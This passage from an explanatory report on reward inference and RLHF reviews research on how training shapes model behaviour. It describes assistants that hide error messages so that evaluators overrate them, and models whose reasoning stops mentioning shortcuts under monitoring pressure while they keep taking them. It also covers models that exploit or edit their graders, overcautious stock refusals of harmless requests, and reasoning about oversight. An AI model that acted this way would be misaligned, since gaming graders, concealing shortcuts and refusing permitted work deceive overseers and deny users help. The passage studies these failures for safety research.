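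They tested it on models trained with five known reward models. The rank correlation between the inferred and true scores was between 0.81 and 0.89, where 1 means the same order, and the two agreed on 84 to 88% of pairs. A new model trained on the inferred reward won 48% of comparisons with the original trained model, so the two were nearly indistinguishable. Imitating the trained model's answers won 39%. DPO, with the trained model's answers as the preferred ones, won just under 50%, slightly more than the inferred reward.

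Beigi and colleagues state that they need only an objective that explains how training changed the model, not the exact training reward. Their data could supply no more than this, because the comparison does not determine the term that depends only on the prompt, and an auditor who does not know β cannot recover the reward's scale.

They wanted a separate reward to find out which parts of it the model exploits. They split the score into contributions from many simple features, and looked for features that were unusually active in answers known to have earned undeserved reward. These included restatement, padding and needless caveats in a model that had learned to write at length, and stock refusals in an overcautious model. Penalising such features cut refusals of harmless requests from 23% to 8%. The method needs perhaps 100 to 500 examples of a fault, so it is better at explaining known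 faults than at discovering new ones.

All three studies assume that training pushed the model close to the best policy for its reward. But training can reward only what the model tries. If the reward is high for an answer that the model never wrote during training, its behaviour will not reveal this.

Language models can also infer rewards from behaviour. In *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026), a language model reads expert demonstrations and writes the reward as a short program. A search procedure keeps the programs that best separate expert states from others and returns their mistakes to the language model for revision. On a simulated four-legged robot, agents trained with these programs scored about 5,700 to 6,100, compared with 4,308 for adversarial IRL and 6,239 for training on the true reward. On a simulated humanoid, adversarial IRL did better. A program is no more certain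 than a neural network to be the expert's true reward, but a person can read it. For example, a designer can notice that a program rewards pressing a particular button instead of reaching a particular screen before a change in the button layout makes the reward wrong.

### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

When people do supply the reward, their feedback depends on what they can see. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AI Deceives You*, studied people who make ideal noisy comparisons but see only observations of the state. A person who sees observations o forms a belief B(s|o) about what really happened, and judges by the expected total reward under that belief. If G is the true total and each sequence of states s produces one sequence of observations o(s), standard RLHF will infer

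$$G_{\text{obs}}(s)=\sum_{s'}B\big(s'\mid o(s)\big)\,G(s')$$

In their main example, an assistant installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose a working installation is worth 1 to the user, no attempt is worth 0, and a failure with a visible error is worth −1. A hidden failure is worth −2, because the user has to track it down later. An empty log appears both when the assistant did nothing and when it hid an error, and the user thinks the first explanation is 80% likely. An empty log therefore looks worth 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × (−2) = −0.4. If 60% of installations succeed, the averages are as follows:

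| What the assistant does | True average | Average that RLHF infers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | −0.4 |
| Installs and shows any error | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Installs and hides any error | −0.2 | 0.44 |

Training on this feedback favours hiding errors, which is the worst of the three. Unlike in a corrupted reward channel, the feedback was reported accurately, and it was correct given what the user believed. More comparisons from the same user would only confirm the mistake.

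Lang and colleagues define two ways a policy can go wrong like this, without referring to intentions. In deceptive inflation, the policy looks at least as good as an alternative, and people overestimate it more than they would the alternative. In overjustification, people underestimate the policy less than they would the alternative, but it earns less true reward. An example is an assistant that fills the screen with detailed logs the user did not want.

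They prove that, if RLHF prefers a policy that is not truly the best, the policy must show at least one of these faults relative to the best one. This is because a policy's apparent value is its true value plus the average overestimate minus the average underestimate, so a policy with a lower true value can look as good as the best one only if people overestimate it more or underestimate it less.

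A designer who knows what people believe can sometimes infer the true reward from their feedback, but not always. In the installation example, the designer learns only that 0.8 times the value of doing nothing plus 0.2 times the value of a hidden failure is −0.4. Values of 0 and −2 fit, but so do −0.5 and 0, under which hiding a failure would carry no penalty. More feedback on the same observations would not settle which pair is right, but a log of whether the assistant tried to install anything would let people tell doing nothing from a hidden failure.

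### Graders within the agent's reach

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor it for signs that a model is looking for a shortcut, such as making a program pass its tests without solving the problem. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on what can happen when training acts directly on this reasoning. The figures come from a small run that did not contribute to any released model.

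During training, wording about shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the decline in the first run.

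This result is expected in the token-level MDP because the words of the reasoning are actions like any others, so a reward or penalty that depends on them changes which words the model writes. If mentioning a shortcut lowers the reward, the model can stop using the shortcut or just stop mentioning it, and an unmentioned shortcut still earns reward. For anyone who monitors the reasoning, the effect is similar to that of the hidden error messages.

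Models can also stop mentioning their cheating when no penalty is aimed at their reasoning. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a 2026 study, found that openly available models consistently learned to exploit their graders during training. When the training included a KL penalty, the models still exploited the graders, but their reasoning described solving the problem honestly. This is probably because the penalty applies to every token and the reference model seldom wrote about cheating, so each sentence about cheating lowered the reward.

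OpenAI reports that its models increasingly reason about feedback and oversight that are not part of the task's scenario. This happened in alignment tests, capability tests and games. OpenAI calls this reasoning "metagaming" and considers it harmless in itself, but a model needs it to get around monitoring. Metagaming may also stop appearing in the models' written reasoning as training continues.

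The usual rule places the reward computation outside the agent, but these reports show that a model can still exploit the grader by learning what it checks and producing exactly that. Agents with tools may also be able to change the grader. If the tests are in the same folder as the code, editing them is one of the agent's available actions, and the grader is part of the state.

A developer can prevent the agent from editing the tests by denying it permission, which changes the environment. But if the tests accept a wrong answer, only a better reward can fix the problem.
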